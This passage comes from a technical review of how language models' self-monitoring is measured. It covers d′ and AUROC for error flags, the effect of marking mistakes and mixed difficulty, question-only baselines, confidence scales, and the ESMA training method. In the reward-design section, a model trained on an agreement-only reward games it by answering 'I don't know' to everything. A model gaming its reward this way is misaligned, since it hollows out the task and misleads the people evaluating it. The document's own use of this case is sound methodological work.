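The ratio can mislead the user. A model with a type 1 d′ of 0.5 that makes full use of its evidence has a ratio of 1, but it gets 40% of its answers wrong and its AUROC is only 0.58. DeepSeek had a ratio of 0.69 when classifying text as positive or negative, but its AUROC was 0.80, so its confidence would be far more useful for finding errors.

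Users also care about the accuracy of the answers they keep. Cacioli calculated what would happen if a user kept only the half of each model's trivia answers with the highest token probability:

| | Accuracy on all answers | Accuracy on the half kept | Gain | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B base | 47.8% | 74.0% | 26 points | 48 points |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.4% | 82.8% | 24 points | 42 points |
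| Gemma-2-9B | 62.7% | 80.1% | 17 points | 37 points |

(The last column is calculated here. It assumes that the half kept contains as many right answers as possible.)

Cacioli found that the share of uncertainty removed ranked all four models in the same order as their gains. This may be partly because the less accurate models had more room to improve. Llama-3-8B-Instruct achieved more of its maximum possible gain than the base version did. It also had the most accurate answers after the selection, so a user would choose it over the base version even though its confidence was less informative.

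A researcher measuring how well a model monitors itself should account for how well it does the task. If extra training raises a model's accuracy on a two-choice task, its AUROC will probably rise too, even if its error flags use no larger a share of its evidence than before. The researcher can compare efficiency ratios, or adjust the difficulty so that accuracy is the same before and after training and then compare AUROC. Fleming and Lau describe both approaches for people.

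For open-ended questions, no correction for accuracy is well established, and it isn't clear whether one should raise or lower the scores of more accurate models. In Cacioli's trivia test, the most accurate model had the lowest AUROC, the reverse of what the two-choice model predicts. Researchers can still report accuracy alongside AUROC. If two models differ widely in accuracy, a difference in AUROC isn't enough to show that one monitors itself better.

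## How do marking mistakes and the choice of questions change d′?

Every calculation so far has assumed that the evaluator knows which answers are wrong. In practice, a program or another language model usually marks the answers, and it makes mistakes. The choice of questions also affects d′, because it determines which errors occur and how easy they are to spot.

### When the marker rejects right answers

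Suppose that in the 60-answer example the marker rejects nine of the 45 right answers, perhaps because their wording differs from the answer key. One of the nine carries a flag. The table becomes:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Marked wrong** | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| **Marked right** | 4 | 32 | 36 |

The model and its flags are the same as before, but d′ falls from 1.47 to 1.01 because H falls from 0.60 to 10/24 = 0.42 while F stays at 0.11. Precision rises from 64% to 71% because one false alarm now counts as a hit.

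Marking wrong answers as right lowers both d′ and precision. If the marker instead accepts five of the 15 wrong answers, three of them flagged, H stays at 0.60 but F rises to 8/50 = 0.16. d′ falls to 1.25 and precision to 43%.

Marking right answers as wrong lowers d′ most when the model is accurate. Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 answers right and the marker marks 5% of those as wrong. Nearly half of the answers marked wrong are then actually right, and with the same flag rates d′ falls from 1.47 to 0.87.

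In these examples, the marker's mistakes are unrelated to the flags. If they are related, d′ can rise instead. Suppose the model tends to flag long answers and the marker tends to reject long answers. If the marker rejects four of the five flagged right answers, the measured d′ is 2.45.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for AUROC. Marking mistakes unrelated to the signal add noise and at worst pull AUROC toward 0.5, but mistakes that correlate with it bias AUROC in favor of some signals. The paper also finds that answer length causes such a correlation in practice. Many marking programs count the words an answer shares with the key, which penalizes long answers. The probability of a whole answer also shrinks with each additional token, so long answers look suspect even when they are right.

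Under this kind of marking, answer length predicted errors about as well as some real confidence signals did. When language models marked the answers, length was the worst predictor. Language models also agreed best with people on 450 hand-marked answers, so Santilli and colleagues recommend them as markers, but only after checking them against human marking.

### How a marking correction changed a ranking

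In Cacioli's *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, the original marker accepted an answer only if it exactly matched a listed form of the right answer or was spelled very similarly, so it rejected right answers that gave the name inside a longer sentence. A comparison with 1,200 human judgments showed that it had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's.

Cacioli then changed the program to accept any answer that contained a listed form as consecutive words. The TriviaQA results changed as follows:

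| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | d_a before | d_a after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B base | 42.8% | 47.8% | 1.463 | 1.472 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 54.3% | 58.4% | 1.385 | 1.354 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 42.7% | 56.0% | 1.475 | 1.123 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.0% | 62.7% | 0.964 | 0.996 |

Mistral dropped from first to third both by d_a and by the share of uncertainty that its token probabilities removed. The previous version of the paper had reported that, across all four models, the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence, but Cacioli withdrew that claim.

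Mistral's d_a was too high, whereas random misses would have made it too low. The right answers that the program rejected probably had low token probability, so counting them as wrong made the signal look better than it was.

Cacioli's earlier paper, *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, had reported a missed-match rate of 30.1%. It argued that the misses didn't affect the order of the conditions, because a model gives the same long answers to the same questions at every temperature, so the misses lower all the scores equally. That might be true for one model at several temperatures, but not for models that differ in wordiness. The paper also tried stricter and looser spelling thresholds, which changed d_a by at most 0.081. This check couldn't reveal the problem, because a short name inside a long sentence would fail at all of those thresholds.

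The corrected marker still makes mistakes. In a further check of 630 answers from seven models, 18.4% of the answers it rejected were right, and this share varied by a factor of 2.4 between models. Small differences between the corrected scores are therefore not reliable either.

### Strict judges, lenient judges and incomplete keys

Language models that mark answers also differ in strictness. In *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a person and three models marked the same 200 answers to questions about medical images. The person accepted 52.5%, GPT-5-mini 50.0%, Claude Sonnet 5 54.5% and Gemini 3 Flash 59.5%. Only one person marked the answers, so we can't be sure who was right in each disagreement. If the person was right, a strict marker would tend to raise the measured precision of the flags and a lenient one to lower it.

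Using one model both to flag answers and to mark them is also risky. If it judges a wrong answer to be correct, it will leave the answer unflagged and then mark it right, so the score won't count its worst mistakes as mistakes.

Marking can also go wrong when a test uses planted errors, because the documents may already contain other mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) tests whether models can find five errors planted in each document, and counts every other finding as a false alarm. A model therefore gets a lower precision score when it correctly points out a mistake that was already there.

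### Mixing easy and hard questions

Even with perfect marking, d′ can be well above 0 when the model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones at any given level of difficulty. Suppose a test has 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. The model gets 90% of the easy ones right and flags 10% of its answers to them at random. It gets 40% of the hard ones right and flags 60% of its answers to them, again at random:

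| | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | H | F | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Hard | 36 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| All | 37 of 70 | 33 of 130 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.73 |

The pooled d′ of 0.73 comes entirely from flagging hard questions more often. This d′ is higher than the 0.68 that Gemini 3 Flash scored on trivia.

Pooling can also make d′ understate how well the flags separate wrong answers from right ones. Suppose d′ is 1 in both groups, but the model flags 50% of its right answers to the easy questions and only 16% of those to the hard ones. This might happen if the easy questions were about medicine and the model had learned to flag medical answers more readily. The pooled d′ would be only 0.39.

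Psychologists have measured the first effect in people. Rahnev and Fleming (2019), in *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability*, reanalysed an experiment in which 31 people judged which of two displays contained a higher-contrast pattern. The contrast varied during the test to keep accuracy near 71%. Using all the trials instead of only those at each person's most common contrast raised AUROC by 0.034 and the efficiency ratio by 0.18, although task accuracy was about the same.

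This inflation may not cancel out in a comparison. Guggenmos points out that the mix of easy and hard trials can differ from person to person. The mix can also differ between two language models on the same test, because a question that is hard for one may be easy for the other.

### Does recognizing a hard question count?

In the example above, checking the flagged answers first saves a user time, because 53% of them are wrong, compared with 35% of all answers. But the benefit depends on the mix of questions. Someone who asks only hard questions would gain nothing from the flags, because the flagged answers would be wrong as often as the others.

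Flagging answers because the questions look difficult doesn't count as evidence that a model knows what it knows. Park and colleagues compare this to a person who reports low confidence whenever a question looks difficult, whatever they know about it. To make this shortcut less useful, they taught models invented facts and then tested whether the models could tell which facts they had learned.

Flags that depend only on the question also can't distinguish between different answers to it. If a model answers "Sheffield" on one attempt and "London" on the next, the question is equally difficult both times.

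### Three ways to separate difficulty from self-knowledge

The most direct method is to compare answers to questions of similar difficulty. The evaluator sorts the questions into a few levels and fits the earlier probit regression with a separate flagging threshold for each level:

z(probability of a flag) = −t_level + d′ × W

As before, W is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. In the 200-question example, this gives a d′ of 0.

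This requires a measure of difficulty. *Latent Confidence Alignment for LLM Self-Assessment* (2026) warns that human ratings are a poor substitute for what models find hard. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) used the share of models that got a question wrong, leaving out the model under test because its own mistakes would otherwise make a question count as harder. On two sets of maths problems, this measure's correlations with human-derived difficulty were only 0.35 and 0.54.

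Bao and colleagues then looked only at problems that the model had answered correctly. Its answers still varied more across rewordings of problems that other models found hard, with an average correlation of 0.49. A flag based on this signal would therefore raise more false alarms on hard problems.

The second method is a baseline that uses only the question. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, turned each question into a list of numbers using a text-embedding model with 22.7 million parameters, which stores few facts. A classifier trained on those numbers predicted whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly, with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83 across six datasets. Under the two-curve model, that corresponds to a d′ of 0.6 to 1.3, although the classifier used no information from inside Llama.

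Some of the clues were simple, such as the question's format and subject. A model can guess the answer to a yes/no question correctly half the time, and it may be much better at some subjects than others. Incomplete answer keys also helped, because the classifier can learn which kinds of question have several right answers but only one in the key, and predict an "error" on them.

On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the baseline's AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.58 when the training and test questions came from different subjects. The AUROC of a classifier that read Llama's own activations fell from 0.89 to 0.70, so its lead over the baseline grew. The activations therefore contained information beyond the subject of the question, but much less than the original score suggested.

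A regression can also adjust for known clues. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* describes a game in which a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate. Several models' choices still depended on whether they had answered the question correctly in an earlier test, even after adjustment for surface features such as question length. Unknown clues could explain some of the remaining dependence.

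The third method is to see whether another model can predict the errors equally well. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-70B to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly, and trained Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether Llama would. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%, so Llama had no advantage in predicting its own errors. When the models could also see the answers, Qwen predicted both models' errors better than Llama did, probably because it knew more of the right answers.

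However, this comparison can miss self-knowledge. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found that their models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a signal that predicts one model's errors will also predict most of the other's. They therefore trained classifiers on all the questions but also tested them on only those where one model was right and the other wrong. On these questions, a model's own activations predicted its errors better than another model's did, by about 5%, when the questions were factual, but had no advantage in maths.

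Kumaran and colleagues found further evidence of a signal separate from difficulty. They used one classifier for Gemma's Y or N verdicts and another to estimate how reliably the model knew the answer. The two classifiers relied on almost unrelated patterns in the activations, with a cosine similarity of 0.007 (1 would mean identical patterns and 0 unrelated ones).

### Whose errors are in the test?

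Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma detected planted errors better than its own and had a lower threshold for flagging them. With a flagged error as the hit, c was 1.34 on Gemma's own answers and 0.14 to 0.78 on planted ones. A test with planted errors would therefore also overestimate how readily Gemma flags its own errors.

The gap is even larger for token probability. Cacioli had models assign probabilities to answers the experimenter supplied. These probabilities barely separated right answers in the answer key from the model's own wrong answers, with a d_a of about 0 in most conditions, but they separated the same right answers from randomly chosen wrong ones with a d_a of 1.7 to 3.4. Part of the reason is that wording affects token probability.

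Results also depend on whose answer the model thinks it is checking. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) put identical planted errors either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. Across 14 open models, models reached the right answer 64.5% less often on average when the error was in their own reply. Showing a model its natural errors as if they were the user's helped much less, and the model caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. These tests measure correction, which is harder than flagging.

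*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on synthetic errors still did over 40 percentage points worse on their own errors than on synthetic ones. A claim about self-checking therefore needs to be tested on the model's own mistakes.

### Replies that the program can't read

Sometimes a model rambles, runs out of space or ignores the requested format, and the scoring program can't find a Yes or No. Dropping these cases changes d′ if they are more common among wrong answers. Suppose that the 60-answer example began with 70 questions, and that the evaluator dropped ten with unreadable flags. The model got eight of those ten wrong. There are three ways to treat them:

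| Treatment of the ten replies | H | F | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 9/15 | 5/45 | 1.47 |
| Count them as unflagged | 9/23 | 5/47 | 0.97 |
| Count them as flagged | 17/23 | 7/47 | 1.68 |

How to count a reply whose flag the software can't read depends on what the software does with the answer in use. The reply counts as unflagged if the software shows the answer to the user without a warning, and as flagged if it sends the answer to a person for checking.

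Missing answers distort other signals in the same way. In an example from Bao and colleagues, a model answered seven rewordings of one problem. It chose one option three times, another twice, and gave no readable answer to the other two. Counting the unreadable replies as disagreements, 4 of the 21 pairs of answers agree, which gives a consistency of 0.19. Dropping them would leave 10 pairs, of which 4 agree, and raise the consistency to 0.40.

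The marking program can also be at fault. For *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of self-monitoring, one author checked 220 automatic labels by hand and disagreed with 35, all of which were parsing errors.

### Choosing the threshold on the test data

An evaluator with graded scores can try every threshold and report the best one. This makes even a useless signal look informative, because some threshold will separate the answers fairly well by luck.

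If a test has 20 wrong answers and 20 right ones and the suspicion scores are random, H will exceed F by an average of 17 percentage points at the threshold where H exceeds F the most. That gap gives a d′ of about 0.44 when both rates are near 50%. With 200 answers of each kind, the average gap shrinks to 6 points, or a d′ of about 0.15.

The remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of questions and calculate d′ on another. All the answers to a question have to stay in the same set, for the same reason that the bootstrap resamples whole questions. When there are too few errors to set some aside, the evaluator can use *cross-validation*, which divides the questions into parts, often ten. The evaluator tests each part once, using a threshold chosen on the other parts.

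AUROC doesn't require a threshold, but it can have the same problem if the evaluator tries several prompts or network layers and reports the best result. Ashuach and colleagues avoided this by averaging AUROC over the layers they examined. They also used cross-validation to keep the tuning of each classifier separate from its final test.

### What a report should include

- **Marking accuracy for each model.** Someone should mark a sample by hand without seeing the flags or the automatic marks, drawing from all four cells of the table. For an accurate model, it is often practical to check every answer marked wrong.
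- **The scores after correction.** If the hand check finds mistakes, the report should give d′ and precision before and after fixing them.
- **Results by difficulty and subject.** Each group needs its own four counts, as well as the pooled d′.
- **A question-only baseline.** It should face the same test questions as the model's flags, with its AUROC or d′ alongside theirs. Another model's predictions are a useful second comparison.
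- **The source of the errors.** The report should say who made them, and whether the model saw them as its own.
- **Every excluded reply.** The report should count these separately for right and wrong answers where possible, and give d′ with them counted as flagged and as unflagged.
- **How the evaluator chose the threshold.** This includes how many thresholds, prompts and layers the evaluator tried, and on which questions.

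## Which signals separate wrong from right answers best, and can training improve them?

Signals are best compared on the same answers from the same model. In April 2026, Kumaran and colleagues collected four signals for each of about 7,200 trivia answers by Gemma 3 27B: stated confidence, token probability, a Y/N check of the answer, and internal activations. They repeated the test on 3,500 answers by Qwen 2.5 7B.

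### Stated confidence, token probability and a second look

For Gemma's trivia answers, the AUROCs of 0.74 for stated confidence and 0.76 for token probability each have a margin of error of only about 0.01, because Gemma gave more than 1,700 wrong answers. The check produces just a Y or an N, which gives a d′ instead:

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | H | F | d′ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
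| Gemma, TriviaQA | 1,764 | 5,459 | 0.31 | 0.015 | 1.67 | 1.56 to 1.78 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 1,452 | 2,048 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.63 | 1.52 to 1.74 |
| Gemma, MNLI | 1,378 | 2,017 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.62 |

(The intervals are calculated here with the standard formula. In MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The row covers only the "neutral" items, because Gemma endorsed nearly all of its other answers.)

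Qwen flagged half of its trivia errors and Gemma flagged less than a third, but Qwen also flagged more of its right answers, so their d′ was almost the same. Gemma's check was far less useful on MNLI than on trivia.

Gemma's d′ of 1.67 can't safely be converted to an AUROC for comparison with token probability's 0.76. Gemma flagged only 1.5% of its right answers, and at such a strict threshold a small difference in spread changes the result a lot. The two-curve model would give an AUROC of 0.88. It is safer to hold F at 1.5% and estimate how many errors token probability would catch. The estimate is 12% if the curves have equal spread, and 5% to 18% with the slopes that Cacioli measured for token probability in four other models. Gemma's check caught 31%, so it is probably the better signal at this threshold, though it requires a second query.

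### What internal activations add

The classifier that Kumaran and colleagues trained on Gemma's activations predicted Gemma's Y or N reply to the check with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC was 0.80 for stated confidence, 0.67 for token probability, and 0.83 for the two combined. Among wrong answers alone, it was 0.96 for the classifier and 0.72 for confidence and token probability combined.

All of these figures measure how well a signal predicts the model's verdict, which may be wrong. If Gemma endorses a wrong answer and the classifier predicts that it will, the prediction counts as a success. The classifier's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict but only 0.46 with whether the answer was right. We therefore can't compare its 0.99 with the earlier 0.74 and 0.76, or conclude that activations would catch more errors than the check does. The result does suggest that Gemma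 has largely evaluated its answer before it is asked to verify it, since the activations come from a point in the text before that request.

Qwen's activations also predicted its verdicts well (0.96). Unlike with Gemma, token probability predicted them better than stated confidence did (0.75 against 0.70). Among Qwen's wrong answers, however, stated confidence was again the better predictor. On MNLI, Gemma's stated confidence barely predicted the verdict (0.53), while its activations reached 0.87.

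The activations also contained some information that Gemma's replies did not. When Gemma changed a wrong trivia answer, the new one was right about a third of the time. Gemma's stated confidence didn't predict which changes would succeed (0.52), but its activations did, weakly (0.61). The activations were more predictive for Qwen (0.68) and for Gemma on MNLI (0.86).

Kumaran and colleagues cite 2023 work by Azaria and Mitchell, who trained classifiers to tell true statements from false ones. The classifiers were 60% to 80% accurate and did better than methods based on output probabilities, but d′ can't be calculated from accuracy alone.

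### Errors that activations register and confidence misses

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (*The Knowing-Saying Gap*, 2026) studied errors that enter partway through a calculation. They generated 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps, then made further versions with a wrong result at one step, for example by adding 1 or multiplying by 10, which gave 1,400 versions in all. The model had to continue from the wrong number. They tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, one of them both with and without extended reasoning.

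A classifier reading the activations separated contexts with a planted error from clean ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.985 to 0.997). It still scored above 0.91 on types of error absent from its training. The best signal from token probabilities scored only 0.57 to 0.69. The models' words were even less informative. Without extended reasoning, no model ever hedged. When Goel and colleagues required a confidence score, the models gave almost only two values, and the error rates for the two were indistinguishable.

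Converting the classifier's AUROCs to d′ would be unwise, because when AUROC is this close to 1, d′ depends on the extreme tails of the curves. Under the two-curve model, an AUROC of 0.985 gives a d′ of 3.1, and 0.997 gives 3.9.

The same classifier couldn't predict whether a planted error would make the final answer wrong (0.47 to 0.53). It had learned to recognise planted errors rather than wrong final answers, and it flagged 96% to 100% of the corrupted contexts, so its flags could do little to separate harmful errors from harmless ones.

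This negative result is less certain than the near-perfect detection. The published percentages fit a test with 86 problems per condition, and without extended reasoning the models got only 23% to 31% of them right even when there was no planted error. A planted error could therefore spoil at most about 27 right answers per model, which gives each AUROC a margin of error of roughly 0.13. The published definition also counts a final answer as unspoiled if it was wrong both with and without the planted error, so the test doesn't measure how well activations separate wrong final answers from right ones.

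### How the confidence scale changes the score

Stated confidence might be a better signal on a different scale. In *Beyond 0–100* (previously titled *Rescaling confidence*), Dai and Wang (2026) compared several scales on 3,136 questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. On the usual 0–100 scale, the six main models each used only 15 to 28 different numbers.

They call their measure meta-d′, but the formula they give is z(H) − z(F) at a fixed confidence threshold, which is the ordinary d′ of an error flag. By this measure, a 0–20 scale beat 0–100 in all seven models tested:

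| | 0–5 | 0–20 | 0–100 | 60–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.68 | 1.92 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.41 | 1.73 | 1.65 | 1.25 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.39 | 1.62 | 1.51 | 1.05 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.28 | 1.55 | 1.52 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.30 | 1.52 | 1.42 | 1.12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.22 | 1.48 | 1.40 | not tested |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.08 | 1.34 | 1.22 | 0.85 |

Dai and Wang report that the advantage of the 0–20 scale over the 0–100 scale was statistically significant for every model (p < 0.05). In further tests on general knowledge questions, the advantage persisted at higher temperatures for two models and under two rewordings of the prompt for one of them. But the advantage is small, at 0.03 to 0.12. GPT-5.2 got about 650 questions wrong, so its d′ on either scale has a standard error of roughly 0.07, almost as large as its gain of 0.08. Such a small gain can be significant only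 because Dai and Wang tested both scales on the same questions.

The fixed threshold makes the comparison harder to interpret. Dai and Wang converted every confidence to a number from 0 to 1 and counted it as high if it exceeded 0.9, or 0.95 in a second analysis. A reply of 95 becomes 0.95 on the 0–100 scale, which is above the first cut-off, but only 0.875 on the 60–100 scale, where it therefore counts as a flag. Models tended to keep giving numbers near the top when the scale started at 60, so some of the drop in the last column may come from a shift in the effective threshold. The gain from the 0–20 scale could have a similar cause if the curves differ in spread. AUROC would be better for comparing scales.

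### Are more accurate models worse at monitoring themselves?

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, gave 20 models 524 questions each across six tasks, including attention and social reasoning. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it. The main score is the share of wrong answers withdrawn minus the share of right answers withdrawn, averaged over five of the tasks. A withdrawal is an error flag, so this score is H − F.

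Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest H − F, 39 percentage points, but was ninth in accuracy. GLM-5 was first in accuracy and ninth by H − F. Cacioli describes the two rankings as "largely inverted", but the reported correlation between accuracy and H − F is 0.16, and an inversion would make it strongly negative. With 20 models, the correlation's 95% interval is about −0.30 to 0.56, so the data don't establish a relationship. The paper also cites as support the inverted ranking from *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, which Cacioli later withdrew after correcting the marking.

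H − F also depends on the threshold. A model with a d′ of 1 scores 38 points with its threshold at the halfway point, but only 8 if it withdraws 1% of its right answers. Five models, four of them versions of Gemini, kept at least 95% of their answers and scored near zero. They may be poor at recognising their errors, or their threshold for withdrawing an answer may be very high. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers, although every answer was right in four of the tasks. Its hit rate is undefined in those tasks because it had no wrong answers to withdraw.

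The number of errors is a more serious limit than the number of questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 97.7% of the 88 questions in one task right, so it gave two wrong answers. It withdrew both, along with 7% of its right answers, for a score of 93 points. If it had kept one of the two, it would have scored 43 on that task, and its average would have fallen to about 29 points, dropping it from first place to fourth. GLM-5's score of 59 points on another task depends on five wrong answers.

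Each model also answered each question only once. Cacioli sorted the models into types, such as those that keep almost everything, but moving the cut-offs by five percentage points changes the type of 9 or 10 of the 20 models. All 20 models were available by April 2026, so the results don't describe newer models.

### Training a model to report what it knows

Telling a model whether it was right doesn't reliably make its confidence a better guide to correctness. Ranjan and colleagues tested whether six models remember who supplied a word. When they gave the models feedback, the link between confidence and correctness became weaker in several of them.

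Park and colleagues changed the models' weights instead. They wanted to reward agreement between a model's answer to a question and its separate Yes or No to whether it knows the answer. They argue that ordinary gradient-based training is poorly suited to this, because it can't calculate a gradient across separate contexts. Their method, called ESMA, needs only a total reward. Each round has four steps:

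1. Make 32 copies of the model and add small random changes to the weights of each.
2. Have every copy answer 256 trivia questions and say Yes or No to each one separately.
3. Calculate each copy's reward from both sets of replies.
4. Move the original weights towards the changes that earned above-average rewards and away from those that earned below-average ones.

The last step uses the formula:

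**new weights = old weights + α × (1/32) × Σ Rᵢεᵢ**

Here εᵢ is the random change to copy i, Rᵢ is how many standard deviations that copy's reward is from the average, and α sets the step size. The main training ran for 750 rounds.

For each question, the reward is one point for a right answer plus one point if the Yes or No agrees with the result:

| | Says Yes | Says No |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer right** | 2 | 1 |
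| **Answer wrong** | 0 | 1 |

The point for a right answer discourages deliberate mistakes. If the model were rewarded only for agreement, it could get a perfect score by answering every question wrongly and saying No every time. When Park and colleagues tried the agreement-only reward, the model learned to answer "I don't know" to everything. Smaller steps prevented this, but accuracy still fell from 43% to 36% and d′ reached only 0.65. Under the two-part reward, a model that says No earns one point whether its answer is right or wrong, so it gains nothing by replacing a right answer with a wrong one.

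### What the training changed

The method raised d′ in every open model tested:

| | d′ before | d′ after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20 | 0.93 | 42.9% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.02 | 35.7% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.94 | 50.4% | 60.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.04 | 0.92 | 46.5% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.89 | 53.7% | 55.6% |

In the published results, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model said No to 85% of the questions it got wrong and 77% of those it got right before training. After training, it said No to 69% and 29% respectively, so it missed more of its errors but raised far fewer false alarms.

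For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the AUROC implied by d′ rose from 0.56 to 0.74, but the measured AUROC rose only from 0.67 to 0.75. More than half of the implied gain therefore came from making the model's Yes or No answers better match probabilities that were already informative. For the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models, the implied and measured gains were close.

Park and colleagues also tried more common training methods on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Supervised training on the model's own record of right and wrong answers gave a d′ of 0.40. Two reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO, gave 0.31 and 0.70. ESMA's d′ was higher than GRPO's, with a 99% bootstrap interval of 0.17 to 0.29 for the difference, and GRPO took more than four times as long to train. On the 3-billion-parameter model the gap was narrower, with 1.02 for ESMA and 0.87 for GRPO. A bootstrap on one trained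 model doesn't measure how much the result would vary if the training were repeated.

Training for calibration had much less effect on d′. On the 3-billion-parameter model, it cut expected calibration error from 73% to 2% but raised d′ only from 0.29 to 0.41. R-Tuning, which teaches a model to decline questions beyond its knowledge, raised the measure it targets from 15% to 93% on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, while d′ fell from 0.44 to −0.24.

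### New questions and invented facts

A model could raise its d′ on one set of trivia by learning, for example, that it is usually right about actors and usually wrong about battles. To test for such shortcuts, Park and colleagues gave three trained Qwen models questions from three other datasets. Training raised d′ in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The values ranged from 0.19 to 0.73 before training and from 0.60 to 1.17 after. The 7-billion-parameter model improved least, gaining 0.15 to 0.26 depending on the dataset.

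Raw agreement would have hidden some of this progress. On NQ Open, one of these datasets, the 3-billion-parameter model at first got only 12% of the questions right. Its d′ rose from 0.34 to 0.84, while its raw agreement fell from 83% to 62%.

The training also carried over to school science questions that require some reasoning, though d′ remained low, at 0.22 to 0.53. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered questions in Chinese, Korean and Spanish after training in English, d′ rose by 0.14 to 0.21. But the model got fewer than one in ten of those questions right, so this increase was measured on very few right answers.

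Park and colleagues used invented facts to rule out familiarity, such as saying Yes because a name is famous. They taught the 1.5-billion-parameter model facts about fictional events, using half of the questions in the FictionalQA dataset. Its accuracy on the dataset rose from 1% to 52%, but its d′ was only 0.20. They then applied ESMA using ordinary trivia, without asking the model whether it knew the fictional facts. Its d′ on those facts rose to 0.65, while its accuracy was nearly unchanged at 51%.

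This rules out familiarity with the events from the model's original training, but it may not rule out familiarity with the questions themselves. If the test included the questions used to teach the facts, as an accuracy near 50% suggests, the model could output Yes for the questions it was trained on and No for the rest. Recognizing questions this way would be useful, but it requires less self-knowledge than judging whether the model can recall a particular answer.

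### Letting the model see its answer

After training, the models all reached a similar d′, possibly because each has to output Yes or No without access to its answer. Even Qwen2.5 14B rose only from 0.90 to 0.95, although its AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.77.

Park and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA without showing it its own answer, and measured a d′ of 0.64 before training and 0.94 after. Kumaran and colleagues tested the same model on TriviaQA with its answer shown, and measured a d′ of 1.63 with no special training. The prompts, question samples and marking differed, so the comparison is rough, but showing the answer seems to have helped more than the training did.

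The second study supports this with an experiment in which Kumaran and colleagues replaced the answer's tokens inside the model with averaged values. Qwen's d′ fell from 1.44 to 0.83, which is between the two values measured without the answer in view. They suggest that the remaining d′ comes from clues in the question about its difficulty. In Gemma 3 27B, the same procedure lowered d′ from 1.17 to 0.09, so almost all of its ability to check an answer depended on the answer itself. Neither study tested whether combining training with seeing the answer works better than either alone.
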